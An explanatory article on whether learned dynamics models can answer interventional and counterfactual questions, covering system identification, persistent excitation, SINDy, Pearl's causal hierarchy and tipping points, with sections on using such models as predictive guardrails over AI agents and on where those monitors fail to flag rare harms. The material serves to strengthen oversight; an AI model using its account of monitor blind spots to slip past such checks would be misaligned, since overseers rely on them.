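# Can learned dynamics models be trusted on counterfactual questions, and is that enough for oversight?

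## What is a learned dynamics model, and what makes a question counterfactual?

A learned dynamics model is a program that predicts what a system will do next, using a rule derived from recordings of the system rather than equations an engineer wrote down. Meteorologists use such models to forecast the weather, and roboticists use them to rehearse movements. Developers of AI agents use language models in the same role, to predict what a computer screen will show after a click or a command. Much of the literature calls all of these world models. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes their common core as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who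 proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions on it before taking them.

Learned dynamics models are attractive because asking a model what an action would do takes less time and effort than taking the action. For the same reason, some researchers want to use these models for oversight, which means checking what an AI system is about to do so that people can stop or correct it. But an overseer mostly wants to know about actions that nobody has taken yet, and these are missing from the data the model learned from.

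### The parts of the model

Take a room with an electric heater and a thermostat. The *state*, written s, is whatever one must know about the system now in order to predict it; here the temperature will do. The *action*, a, is what the controller sets: 1 for heater on, 0 for off. Suppose it is 10 °C outside, that every ten minutes the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and that the heater adds two degrees in the same time. Then the temperature ten minutes from now, s′, is

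s′ = f(s, a) + u, where f(s, a) = s − 0.1(s − 10) + 2a.

The term u is noise, such as a draught, a visitor or the sun on the window, and it averages zero. The function f and the noise together make up the *transition rule*, and a learned dynamics model is an estimate of that rule from data.

The thermostat's *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is to turn the heater on at 20 °C or below and off above that. A log of temperatures and heater settings is a *trajectory*. To predict more than one step ahead, we feed the model's prediction back in as the next state. The resulting sequence of predictions is a *rollout*. Starting from 20 °C without noise, the rollout is 20, 21, 19.9, 20.91. Any error in a prediction is also fed back, and Chu and colleagues note that accuracy over one step does not guarantee accuracy over many.

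The general form is s′ = F(s, a, ε), where ε stands for every influence that the controller neither sees nor sets, and the noise need not be additive. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that one can always write a decision process this way, as a fixed function with independent noise as an input, which it calls the "scenario". Separating the noise from the action lets one hold the circumstances fixed and change only the action.

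### Four kinds of question

A user can put four different questions to a model of the room.

1. *Continuation.* The room is at 20 °C and the thermostat runs as it always has. What comes next?
2. *Unseen state.* The log covers temperatures from 18 to 23 °C, and the family returns from holiday to a room at 12 °C. How fast will it warm up? The true rule gives 13.8 °C after ten minutes of heating, but the fitted model has no data from anywhere near there.
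3. *Intervention.* Somebody overrides the thermostat and holds the heater off at 20 °C. The true answer is 19 °C on average. An intervention can also change a parameter: new windows that halve the heat loss would give 21.5 °C with the heater on.
4. *Counterfactual, in the strict sense.* Yesterday at noon the room was at 20 °C and the heater came on, yet ten minutes later the thermometer read 19.5 °C and not the expected 21. What would it have read had the heater stayed off?

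Continuation, intervention and counterfactual correspond to the three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argues that information from one level cannot by itself answer questions at a higher one. Unseen states are a matter of coverage, meaning which states and actions the data contain. They have no level of their own, but they can complicate questions at any of the three.

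Many authors use "counterfactual" more loosely. For Zhang, Wald and colleagues, counterfactual reasoning means predicting the consequences of an action, including actions absent from training. The abstract of *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* equates counterfactual simulation with reasoning about what-if scenarios in general. Most of the questions in both cases would count as interventions in the list above. The stricter sense requires the question to refer to an outcome that somebody has already observed.

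### What a low error on held-out data tests

Developers usually hold out some of the recorded trajectories, fit the model to the rest, and measure its error on the held-out ones. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its data, but it is a much weaker test of the model's answers to what-if questions, because the held-out trajectories come from the same system under the same policy.

A rival model of the room could ignore the heater and add two degrees whenever the temperature is 20 °C or below. Under the thermostat's policy, the heater is on at exactly those temperatures, so the rival matches the true rule on every line of the log, held out or not, and on any line the thermostat will later produce. But if the heater is held off at 20 °C, the rival predicts 21 °C and the room cools to 19 °C. The heater's effect is not identifiable from this log, because two rules fit the log equally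 well and disagree about what happens when the heater is held off. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the general issue as whether a model learns dynamics that respond to interventions or "only plausible continuation statistics".

A model trained on a log can also be wrong when the person who chose the actions saw something the model does not. If the occupants turn on the heater whenever they feel a draught, heating coincides with draughts in the log, and a model given only temperatures will underestimate the heater's effect. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what happens if it doubles the price. It can't learn this from its sales records, because past price rises came at times when customers may have behaved differently. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent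 looking for food in a maze. A well-trained agent's turns indicate where the food is, so a model that takes those turns as input will generate food wherever they lead. Its predictions fit the recorded policy but go wrong when the policy changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) applies this point to planning, because a planner evaluates actions under a different policy from the one that produced the data.

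If the thermostat occasionally flips the heater at random, however, the held-out data will contain heater-off moments at 20 °C, and a low error on those is evidence about that intervention. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states two conditions: the recorded actions must depend only on what the model also sees, plus independent randomness, and they must cover the action in question. Engineers can often arrange this for a heater, but it is harder for a reactor or an AI agent with access to a company's email.

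### Three steps for a case already observed

Random variation in the actions is not enough to answer a strict counterfactual question. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives the standard procedure for answering one, in three steps called abduction, action and prediction.

- *Abduction*: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. The room reached 19.5 °C where f gives 21, so u was −1.5. Perhaps somebody had opened a window.
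- *Action*: change the action and nothing else. Set a to 0 and keep u at −1.5.
- *Prediction*: run the rule again. f(20, 0) is 19, and with the same draught the room would have reached 17.5 °C.

An intervention question would have given 19 °C, the average over all the draughts there might have been.

The gap can be much wider than that. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) considers a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen, where a single coin toss decides whether both are present or neither is. Intervening to strike a match starts a fire half the time. But if we have observed that there is no fire, the toss must have left the room without oxygen, so the probability that striking a match would have started one is zero. We can't derive this answer from the effects of all possible actions, however well we measure them.

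Skipping the first step is an easy mistake with a learned model, because the model will still produce something plausible. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes a driving log in which a red car comes out of a side street, and asks what the camera would have filmed if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives a video model the footage from before the car appeared, together with the new trajectory. The red car isn't in that input, so the model may well generate an empty street. In the paper's notation, the usual method samples from p(Y | H, a′), where H is the shared history and a′ is the alternative action. Answering the question requires p(Y under a′ | H, F⁺), where F⁺ is what the camera went on to record. Such questions come up in incident analysis, safety audits and liability disputes, where the full log exists and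 people want to know about a particular crash.

Abduction is difficult when more than one cause could explain an observation. The reading of 19.5 °C might have come from a draught, or from a worn heater that delivered half a degree instead of two. With the heater off, the temperature would be 17.5 °C in the first case and 19 °C in the second. A longer log might show which fault the building tends to have, but more data can't always settle such questions. *Counterfactual World Models* gives an example in which the outcome under one action is U, a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Under the other action, the outcome is U in one world and 1 − U in a second world. Both worlds produce the same distribution of outcomes under each action, so no experiment that tries one action at a time can tell them apart. Yet after an observed outcome of 0.9, the other action would have given 0.9 in the first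 world and 0.1 in the second. The paper proves that even with unlimited data, a generative model that perfectly reproduces every observable distribution can still pair the outcomes of the two actions incorrectly.

Something from outside the data has to fill the gap. A simulator that can replay the same noise would do it, and so would knowledge of the mechanism. Failing those, one can assume that the disturbance adds the same amount whatever the action. Under that assumption the estimate is simply

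observed outcome + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a),

where μ is the ordinary model's average prediction. For the room this is 19.5 + 19 − 21 = 17.5 °C, correct for the draught and wrong for the worn heater. *Counterfactual World Models* shows that the assumption is a good approximation over short times when action and disturbance act as separate smooth forces, like a boat's engine and the current. The squared error, as a share of the variance the disturbance causes, then shrinks with the square of the time step. Collisions break the assumption, as do faults that scale the command. Factual data alone can never confirm that it holds, so trust in a strict counterfactual always rests partly on what one believes about the mechanism.

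### Three uses in oversight, and what each must get right

Most oversight concerns future outcomes, so it requires predicting the effects of interventions, often from states the data do not cover. How good the model has to be depends on the decision it is used to make.

One use of a learned dynamics model is to screen an agent's actions before they run. If an agent proposes to delete a folder, the model predicts what will follow, and a predicted harm leads to a warning or a block. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guardrails that pass the prediction to the agent as advice from guardrails that can refuse execution. Both kinds need a model that catches rare harms, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that. Suppose 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful. A model that calls every action safe is right 99% of the time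 but catches none of the harmful ones. A model that catches 9 of the 10 and raises 50 false alarms gives far better protection, though it is right only 94.9% of the time. Better measures are recall, which is the share of harmful actions that the model flags, and the number of false alarms, since people switch off a guardrail that raises too many. The model also has to be accurate over several steps, because harm may come well after the action that caused it.

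Another use is to evaluate a policy before deployment by running it in the model instead of in the world. Formally, this is an intervention that replaces one rule for choosing actions with another, and the new rule may lead to states the old one never reached. Buesing and colleagues describe a variant that borrows from the strict counterfactual by inferring the scenarios behind recorded episodes and then running the new policy on them. This gives the same answer on average as inventing scenarios from scratch if the model is perfect, and at least keeps the test tied to circumstances that really arose if it isn't.

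A model used to pick the best of several candidates needs to get their order right. Suppose three robot policies succeed 80, 60 and 40% of the time and the model predicts 50, 30 and 10%. Every estimate is 30 points too low, but the ranking is perfect. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) therefore scores order separately, using the mean maximum rank violation. This metric takes, for each policy, the largest real gap in success rate between it and any policy the model places on the wrong side of it, then averages those gaps across policies. In this example it is zero. Policies with similar success rates can still be ranked in the wrong order by chance, so *AnyRank* (2026) calls for a ranking method that keeps the probability of a wrong order below a limit the user sets.

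A ranking alone can't show whether the best policy is good enough to release, and a ranking by success rate can put a policy first even if its rare failures are disastrous. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *GigaWorld-1* that scores should preserve "the ranking, success prediction, and risk profile" found in the real world.

The remaining use is to forecast the effect of a decision. Zhang, Wald and colleagues imagine an incident commander who tests evacuation plans in a model while a wildfire approaches a suburb. To choose between plans, the commander needs probabilities from the model. The textbook rule, in Pearl's notation, is to choose the option x with the highest sum of P(Y_x = y) · U(y) over outcomes y, where P(Y_x = y) is the chance of outcome y if one does x, and U(y) is the value of that outcome. If being caught by the fire is a hundred times as bad as evacuating, waiting is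 the worse choice once the chance of being caught exceeds 1%. A model might rank every night of the season correctly by danger and still estimate the chance at 0.5% on a night when it is 3%, in which case a commander who relies on the model will wait when evacuating is the better choice.

The usual check on probabilities is calibration, which means that about a fifth of the events to which a model gives a 20% chance should happen. A model can pass this check by always predicting the long-run average, so its forecasts must also distinguish dangerous nights from safe ones. When the forecasts inform a decision, only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. If the commander evacuates, the forecast for waiting can't be scored because nobody finds out what would have happened.

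## When do recorded trajectories determine the transition rule?

No one could infer the heater's effect from the thermostat's log, because the temperature always determined the heater setting. Control engineers faced this problem decades before anyone trained a world model. They call deriving a system's rule from records of its inputs and responses *system identification*, and Lennart Ljung's *System Identification: Theory for the User* is the standard textbook. For linear systems, the theory gives an exact test of whether a set of records is enough to determine the rule.

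### The rank condition

A linear system without noise follows the rule

x′ = Ax + Bu,

where x is the state, x′ is the next state and u is now the action, which engineers call the input. The state consists of n numbers and the input of m numbers. The coefficients in A and B are unknown.

*The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) starts with the set of all systems that could have produced the records. The records determine the answer to a question if that answer is the same for every system in the set. The same records may therefore be enough to answer one question but not another.

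To identify the rule completely, the set must contain a single system. Write each record as a column, with the state on top and the input below it. The set contains one system exactly when

rank [x(0) … x(T−1) ; u(0) … u(T−1)] = n + m.

In words, no weighted sum of the state and input components, with weights not all zero, may equal zero in every record. If one does, adding any multiple of it to the rule gives a new rule that fits the records exactly as well.

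### A controller that hides an instability

Take a system with one state variable and one input:

x′ = 1.2x + u.

Left alone, it grows by 20% at every step. A controller keeps it in check by setting u = −0.7x, so every record shows x′ = 0.5x. The sum 0.7x + u is zero throughout the log, and therefore the rule

x′ = 1.2x + u + c(0.7x + u)

fits perfectly whatever the value of c. With c = 0 this is the truth. With c = −1 it becomes x′ = 0.5x, a system that calms down by itself and on which the input has no effect.

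If the controller is switched off at x = 1, the true state after ten steps is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, while the rival predicts 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Other values of c give different predictions. With c = 1, for example, the rule is x′ = 1.9x + 2u, and the predicted state is about 613.

A longer log doesn't help, since every further record satisfies the same equation. Noise in the system doesn't help either, because a disturbance that changes x changes u with it. A better controller makes the problem worse, because setting u = −1.2x brings the state to zero in one step and the log contains only zeros after that.

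This is a general problem with feedback. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), on electricity demand, notes that identification is not feasible when the feedback is constant and no outside signal enters the loop. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows that an experimenter who sets the input directly can identify a process completely, but cannot separate the strength of the process from the strength of the controller once a controller closes the loop. Prior knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. The log above gives only one equation, a − 0.7b = 0.5, for the two coefficients in x′ = ax + bu, but an engineer who knows from the actuator's design that b = 1 can work out that a = 1.2.

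Recorded trajectories also can't separate the effects of two external causes that rise and fall together, and at least one learned climate emulator has confused the effects of such a pair.

The records may even be enough to find a controller that stabilises a system without showing what would happen if control stopped. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with two state variables, one input and a log of only two steps. Infinitely many systems fit the log, and the controller u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ stabilises all of them. One of these systems ignores its input and is stable by itself, but the true system is unstable without control, so the log isn't enough to tell whether a controller is needed.

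Data from a well-behaved policy may not show what misbehaviour would do. Suppose an AI agent always makes a backup before it deletes a folder, so no deletion in its log causes a lasting loss. A model trained on that log could learn that backups make deletion safe, or that deletion is harmless even without them. Either rule would predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour equally well. The difference matters if the agent skips a backup, which is when an overseer would most want a warning.

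### Breaking the tie with random variation

The remedy is to vary the input for reasons unrelated to the state. Let u = −0.7x + e, where e is a small random number, and start from x = 1. If e is 0.1, then u = −0.6 and the next state is 0.6, where the rival predicts 0.5. If e is then −0.1, the input is −0.52 and the next state is 0.2. These two records give two equations,

a − 0.6b = 0.6 and 0.6a − 0.52b = 0.2,

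and the only solution is a = 1.2, b = 1. Switching between two controllers would also work. A spell with u = −0.5x would show x′ = 0.7x, which supplies the missing second equation.

Engineers call variation of this kind *excitation*. An input is *persistently exciting* of order L if no single linear relation holds for every run of L consecutive values. A constant input is persistently exciting of order 1 but not of order 2, because the difference between consecutive values is always zero. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) proved in *A note on persistency of excitation* that a persistently exciting input of order n + 1 guarantees the rank condition if the system is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other. An experimenter can therefore choose an adequate input in advance, without knowing the system. For ten state variables and two inputs, such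 an input needs at least 32 steps, so without noise the amount of data is rarely the obstacle.

An input that is not persistently exciting may still determine the transition rule by luck. Suppose the system is x′ = ax + bu, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, and the input is constant at u = 1. If the system starts at x = 0, the first two steps determine both coefficients. But if it starts at x = 2, it stays there, and any coefficients with 2a + b = 2 fit the log. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) proves that persistent excitation is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee to hold for all controllable systems.

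With noise, the size of the variation matters too. If random disturbances in the system have standard deviation σ_w and the deliberate variation has standard deviation σ_e, then after T records the standard error of b is roughly

σ_w / (σ_e √T).

When the deliberate variation is a tenth as large as the disturbances, it takes about 10,000 records to bring the error down to 0.1.

Noise also makes the rank condition unreliable as a test. A little noise can give a data matrix full rank by itself, as Coulson, van Waarde and Dörfler (2022) point out in *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control*. Suppose the controller reads x exactly, while the log records x from a second, slightly noisy sensor. The logged x and u no longer satisfy 0.7x + u = 0, so the log passes the test. But u is now a more accurate record of the true state than the logged x, so with enough data ordinary regression settles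 near x′ = −0.71u. This rule gets the sign of the input's effect wrong and predicts that with the controller off the state will drop to zero at once. Coulson and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a lower limit on the smallest singular value of the data matrix, which measures how much the records vary in the direction where they vary least.

Excitation disturbs the system. *Online learning of data-driven controllers for unknown switched linear systems* (2021) shows that adding a slight perturbation to a feedback law, in proportion to the size of the state, is enough to keep the input persistently exciting. But with noise, precise estimates require larger perturbations. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a controller steers a simulated robot towards a target while random inputs with a standard deviation of 10 or 50 disturb it, and the stronger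 inputs take the robot much further off its intended path. For the agent that deletes folders, the equivalent experiment would be to skip the backup at random, which is acceptable in a sandbox but not on a company's servers.

### Choosing equations from a list

Most systems aren't linear, and their recorded trajectories don't determine the transition rule unless we restrict the kinds of rule that may be true. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, or SINDy, restricts them to short equations built from a list of candidate terms. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced the method in *Discovering governing equations from data*.

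1. Record the state at many moments, along with its rate of change.
2. Compute the value of every candidate term at each moment. The list, or *library*, might contain 1, x, y, x², xy, sin x and so on.
3. Use ordinary least squares to express the rates of change as a weighted sum of the candidates.
4. Set every weight below some threshold to zero, refit the remaining ones, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

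Held-out data help to choose the threshold, since a very low one keeps spurious terms and a very high one removes real ones.

Brunton and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere whose motion is chaotic. Its equations are

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz.

The library held all products of x, y and z up to the fifth degree, giving 56 candidate terms per equation and 168 weights in all. The algorithm identified the seven weights that should be nonzero and estimated them to within 0.03%.

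A rule of this kind can hold far from the data because its few weights are the same everywhere, so measuring them accurately in one region determines the rule in every other. Brunton and colleagues compare this with the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's ellipses describe the planets' orbits but don't predict how a planet would move if something knocked it off course. Newton's law does, and engineers can use it to land a spacecraft on the moon.

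Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved this as a theorem in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. If the library contains the right terms, a single trajectory determines the rule over the whole state space, unless that trajectory satisfies an algebraic equation built from the library's own terms. The exception is the feedback problem again. For example, if a trajectory runs round the circle x² + y² = 1, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the rule doesn't affect the fit. Göring and colleagues demonstrate this on a system with two closed orbits, only one of which satisfies such an equation. SINDy fails to recover the rule from that orbit but recovers it from the other.

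Brunton and colleagues had found the same exception in a simulated flow past a cylinder. Three quantities summarise the flow: x and y describe the swirls that the cylinder sheds, and z describes a shift in the average flow. The true rule contains the product xz. Once the flow has settled into regular shedding, however, z stays close to x² + y², so xz and x(x² + y²) have nearly the same value in every record. Trained only on the settled flow, SINDy wrongly selected the cubic terms. When the researchers added records of the flow as it settled, SINDy selected the correct quadratic terms.

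When several rules fit the recorded trajectories equally well, choosing the shortest equation doesn't necessarily give the true one. In the feedback example, the true rule has two terms and the false rule x′ = 0.5x has one, so a method that minimises the number of terms will select the false rule.

A fit can look excellent even when the library lacks a term the system needs. The pull of gravity on a pendulum at angle θ is proportional to sin θ. Suppose the library contains only powers of θ up to the third, the data cover small swings, and the method arrives at θ − θ³/6. At half a radian, about 29 degrees, this formula is accurate to within 0.1%. With the pendulum balanced upside down, at θ = π, the true pull is zero, but the formula gives −2.03, about twice the size of gravity's maximum pull. Göring and colleagues saw a similar failure on the Duffing oscillator, a standard test system whose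 equation contains a cubic term. When the library lacked that term, SINDy was at best right locally.

A poor fit to the training data is therefore a sign of missing terms, but a good fit doesn't show that none are missing. Including every conceivable term doesn't solve this, because many combinations then fit equally well. Brunton and colleagues saw this even with a simple linear system of three variables. The algorithm identified the system correctly from a library of second- or third-degree terms, but failed once they added fourth- or fifth-degree terms.

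SINDy's usefulness thus depends on how much people already know about the system. Many textbook models in physics, chemistry and epidemiology consist of a few polynomial terms. For the brain or the climate, Göring and colleagues regard polynomials as a convenient simplification at best, and report that SINDy fails on many real datasets from complex systems. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) give the same assessment in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. Neural networks can approximate almost any rule, so they avoid the problem of missing terms. But they lack the restriction that made one trajectory enough, so a *basin of attraction* (a set of starting states that all lead to the same long-run behaviour) may remain undetermined if no recorded trajectory enters it.

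### Seeing, doing and imagining

In the feedback example, the true rule and its rival match on the whole log but differ once somebody switches the controller off, so the example separates the first two levels of Pearl's hierarchy. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) calls such models "history-equivalent".

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three levels with a medical example. A drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure. The drug looks beneficial in the hospital's records, where 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But it is harmful on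 average, since 25% of patients would survive if everybody took it and 40% would survive if nobody did.

The third level concerns particular patients. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, and about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it, so the doctors had chosen well. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate these figures because they wrote the example and know its mechanism. A hospital could not get them from a trial because, as Pearl points out, nobody can rerun a trial on the same patients without the drug.

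Two simple models of a medical treatment show why. Let X be 1 if a patient receives the treatment and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. A hidden fair coin toss U, also 0 or 1, represents everything else about the patient. In the first model, the treatment has no effect and Y = U. In the second, Y = X xor U, so the patient survives when exactly one of X and U is 1.

| Hidden coin | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated |
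|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| U = 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

In both models the survival rate is 50% with or without the treatment, so a randomised trial of any size could not distinguish them. They differ on what would have happened to a patient who took the treatment and died. In the first model the coin must have been 0 and the patient would have died anyway, while in the second it must have been 1 and the patient would have survived without the treatment.

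Trials do put limits on the answer. Suppose that 90% of patients survive with a treatment and 10% survive without it. The treatment must then save at least 80% of patients, the difference between the two rates, and at most the 90% who survive with it. So between 89% and 100% of the treated survivors would have died without it. When an action has a large effect, the limits are often narrow enough to be useful. In the coin example, the average effect is zero, and the treatment could save anywhere from 0 to 50% of patients.

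Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such ambiguity is the normal case. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. For almost every such model, there is another that agrees with it on all questions at the lower levels and disagrees on some question higher up. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One can construct a model that disagrees only at the top level by taking two hidden circumstances that lead to different outcomes under some action and swapping those outcomes with a small probability. This keeps the results of every experiment the same but changes how outcomes are paired across actions.

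The exceptions include some useful cases. If Y copies X with no hidden influence, experiments determine everything. The same is true of the noise-free system x′ = 1.2x + u once its coefficients are known, and of software that can restart from a saved state with the same random seed. The theorem shows that data from a lower level need to be combined with assumptions about the mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible.

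### Assumptions that settle the counterfactual

The commonest such assumption is that the hidden influence is *monotone*. Write the outcome as y = f(x, u), where x is the action and u is now a hidden number that doesn't depend on it. If a higher u always means a higher y, whatever the action, then an outcome keeps its rank. Somebody whose result was at the 5th percentile among people who received one action would have been at the 5th percentile under the other. The counterfactual outcome is

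y* = F_x′⁻¹(F_x(y)),

where F_x(y) is the share of outcomes under action x that are at or below y, F_x′ is the same for the alternative action x′, and the inverse turns a percentile back into an outcome. An experiment can measure both curves. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves that this makes the answer unique when the outcome is a single continuous number and f is smooth and strictly increasing in u for every action, or strictly decreasing for every action. The assumption of an additive disturbance, which gave 17.5 °C for the room with the draught, is a special case.

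Even if f is invertible, meaning that u can be worked out from the action and the outcome, recorded trajectories may not determine it. In the earlier example, one action gives u in both worlds, and the other gives u in the first world and 1 − u in the second. Both worlds are invertible, but they disagree about the counterfactual because in the second world a higher u raises the outcome under one action and lowers it under the other. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) makes the same point with almost the same pair.

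When an outcome has several components, "higher" has no obvious meaning, and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives conditions that replace rank. For categorical outcomes, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) requires the user to order the categories first. If death is ranked below survival, the rule Y = U is monotone and Y = X xor U is not, so the monotonicity assumption would select the model in which the treatment has no effect. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) studies what must replace the assumption when it fails.

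In medicine, monotone noise means that a treatment never helps some patients and harms others. The drug in the hospital example would do both, saving 7.5% of the population and killing 22.5%, but a randomised trial would show only the net effect, a fall of 15 percentage points in survival. An analyst who assumed monotone noise would conclude that the drug had never saved anyone.

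## Can a learned model predict a regime the system never entered?

Some of the most important what-if questions are about a system whose behaviour changes, such as a fishery that collapses or a power grid that blacks out. Records of normal operation don't show what happens then. A system can enter a new *regime*, meaning a range of states or parameters with one kind of long-run behaviour, because something pushes its state far enough or because conditions change. Similarly, a marble in a landscape with two valleys can move from one to the other because it is pushed over the ridge or because the landscape changes shape.

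### A marble in two valleys

The marble is an informal picture of the Duffing oscillator, the system that SINDy got wrong when its library lacked a cubic term. With position x, velocity y and a constant sideways push p, its equations are

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³ + p.

Without a push, friction brings the marble to rest at the bottom of one of the two valleys, at x = −3.16 or x = 3.16. Each resting point is an *attractor*, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then never leave. An attractor can also be a loop, which gives a steady oscillation, or, in a chaotic system, a tangled shape on which trajectories wander forever without repeating. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its *basin*, and a system with more than one attractor is *multistable*. If the marble is always released in the right-hand basin, the log contains no evidence that the left-hand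 valley exists.

Suppose the marble rests in the left-hand valley. As the push slowly increases, the valley gets shallower, and at p = 1.2 the marble rests at x = −2. At about p = 1.22 the valley disappears, and the marble rolls across to x = 3.7. The valley's disappearance is a *bifurcation*, a change in which attractors appear, vanish or change their nature as a parameter varies. The push at which it happens is a *tipping point*, a threshold at which a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour, often one that is hard to reverse. Easing the push back to 1.2 leaves the marble in the right-hand valley, and only a push of more than 1.22 in the opposite direction will bring it back. A log that ends at p = 1 shows the resting point moving gradually from −3.16 to −2.42 but does not include the jump.

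### Scoring a model by its long-run behaviour

The usual score for a prediction is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between predicted and true states. Göring and colleagues give three reasons not to use it to judge predictions about unseen regimes. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially, so even a perfect model scores badly if its starting state is slightly off. The score also doesn't measure long-run properties such as the shape of an attractor, and it may not reveal that the model is missing a whole attractor.

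They propose two other measures, both of which average over starting states from the whole region of interest. The *statistical error* compares how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The *topological error* is the share of starting states for which the model predicts the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. To count as right, the predicted attractor must lie close to the true one, and nearby trajectories on it must separate or converge in the same way and at a similar rate.

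If a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. The marble's two valleys are mirror images, so a model that reproduces only one of them has a topological error of about a half. But like overall accuracy, these scores can hide a rare danger. If a reactor's dangerous basin takes up 1% of its state space, missing it worsens a model's score by only one point in a hundred. Computing either score also requires the true system, which in practice limits them to simulations.

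### Why a flexible model can miss a basin

Göring and colleagues prove that data from one basin can't determine what happens in another if the learner may choose any smooth rule. Let f be the true rule. Pick a small patch in the unseen basin, away from its attractor, and take a smooth "bump" function Λ that equals 1 on the patch and falls to 0 a little way outside it. Let s be a rule that draws trajectories to some point in the patch. Then

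g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x)(s(x) − f(x))

equals f wherever Λ is zero, which includes the entire training basin, and equals s on the patch. It therefore fits the training data perfectly but has an attractor that doesn't exist. Moving the point gives infinitely many such rules. No choice of training loss helps, because g and f make identical predictions on all the data.

The proof leaves open which rule a network will learn, and the network's inductive bias might happen to favour the true one. To test this, Göring and colleagues trained three types of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one of the marble's valleys. The three were a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step; a neural ODE, a network that outputs rates of change for a numerical solver to add up; and a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with mostly random weights. All three reproduced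 the training valley and failed on the other one, typically by sending trajectories that start there to the attractor in the training valley. SINDy, given the right library, reproduced both valleys.

More data from the same valley made no difference to the recurrent network, however much the researchers added. All three types of model learned the whole system once the data came from both valleys, so they could represent it. Part of the problem is that a recurrent network with random initial weights of the usual size has only one resting point before training, and larger weights make training nearly impossible.

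Further training can also make a model less accurate in a regime it had already learned. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had learned both valleys and trained them further on one. The error in that valley hardly changed, while the error in the other rose about twentyfold. If this holds more widely, updating a model on recent records of normal operation could make it inaccurate in rare regimes it once predicted well, and a test on normal operation would not reveal the loss.

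Standard benchmarks would rarely expose the problem either. Göring and colleagues found only three uses of explicitly multistable systems in 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data.

### Predicting a collapse just past the threshold

A new parameter value may be an easier test than a new basin, because the data can show how the system responds to changes in the parameter. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) compared reservoir computers with transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Both received the parameter's current value as an extra input.

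The main example is a simulated food chain with a resource, a consumer that eats it and a predator that eats the consumer. The parameter K is the amount of resource the environment can sustain. Below about K = 0.99976, the populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above it, they fluctuate similarly for a while and then the predator dies out. This transition is a *boundary crisis*, in which a chaotic attractor touches the edge of its basin and trajectories begin to escape. The models were trained on K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and tested at K = 1.0.

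The other three systems are an electricity network whose voltage collapses as demand rises; the Ikeda map, which describes a laser pulse in an optical cavity; and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes flame fronts. In the last, "collapse" means a change from chaos to a regular travelling wave. According to Zhai and colleagues, none of the first three has equations sparse enough for SINDy to identify.

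Both types of model did well on the training values. The transformers' forecasts stayed reasonably accurate for four to five Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7). At the test values, however, the transformers' forecasts kept oscillating and never showed a collapse, while the reservoir computers predicted the collapse in all but a few cases.

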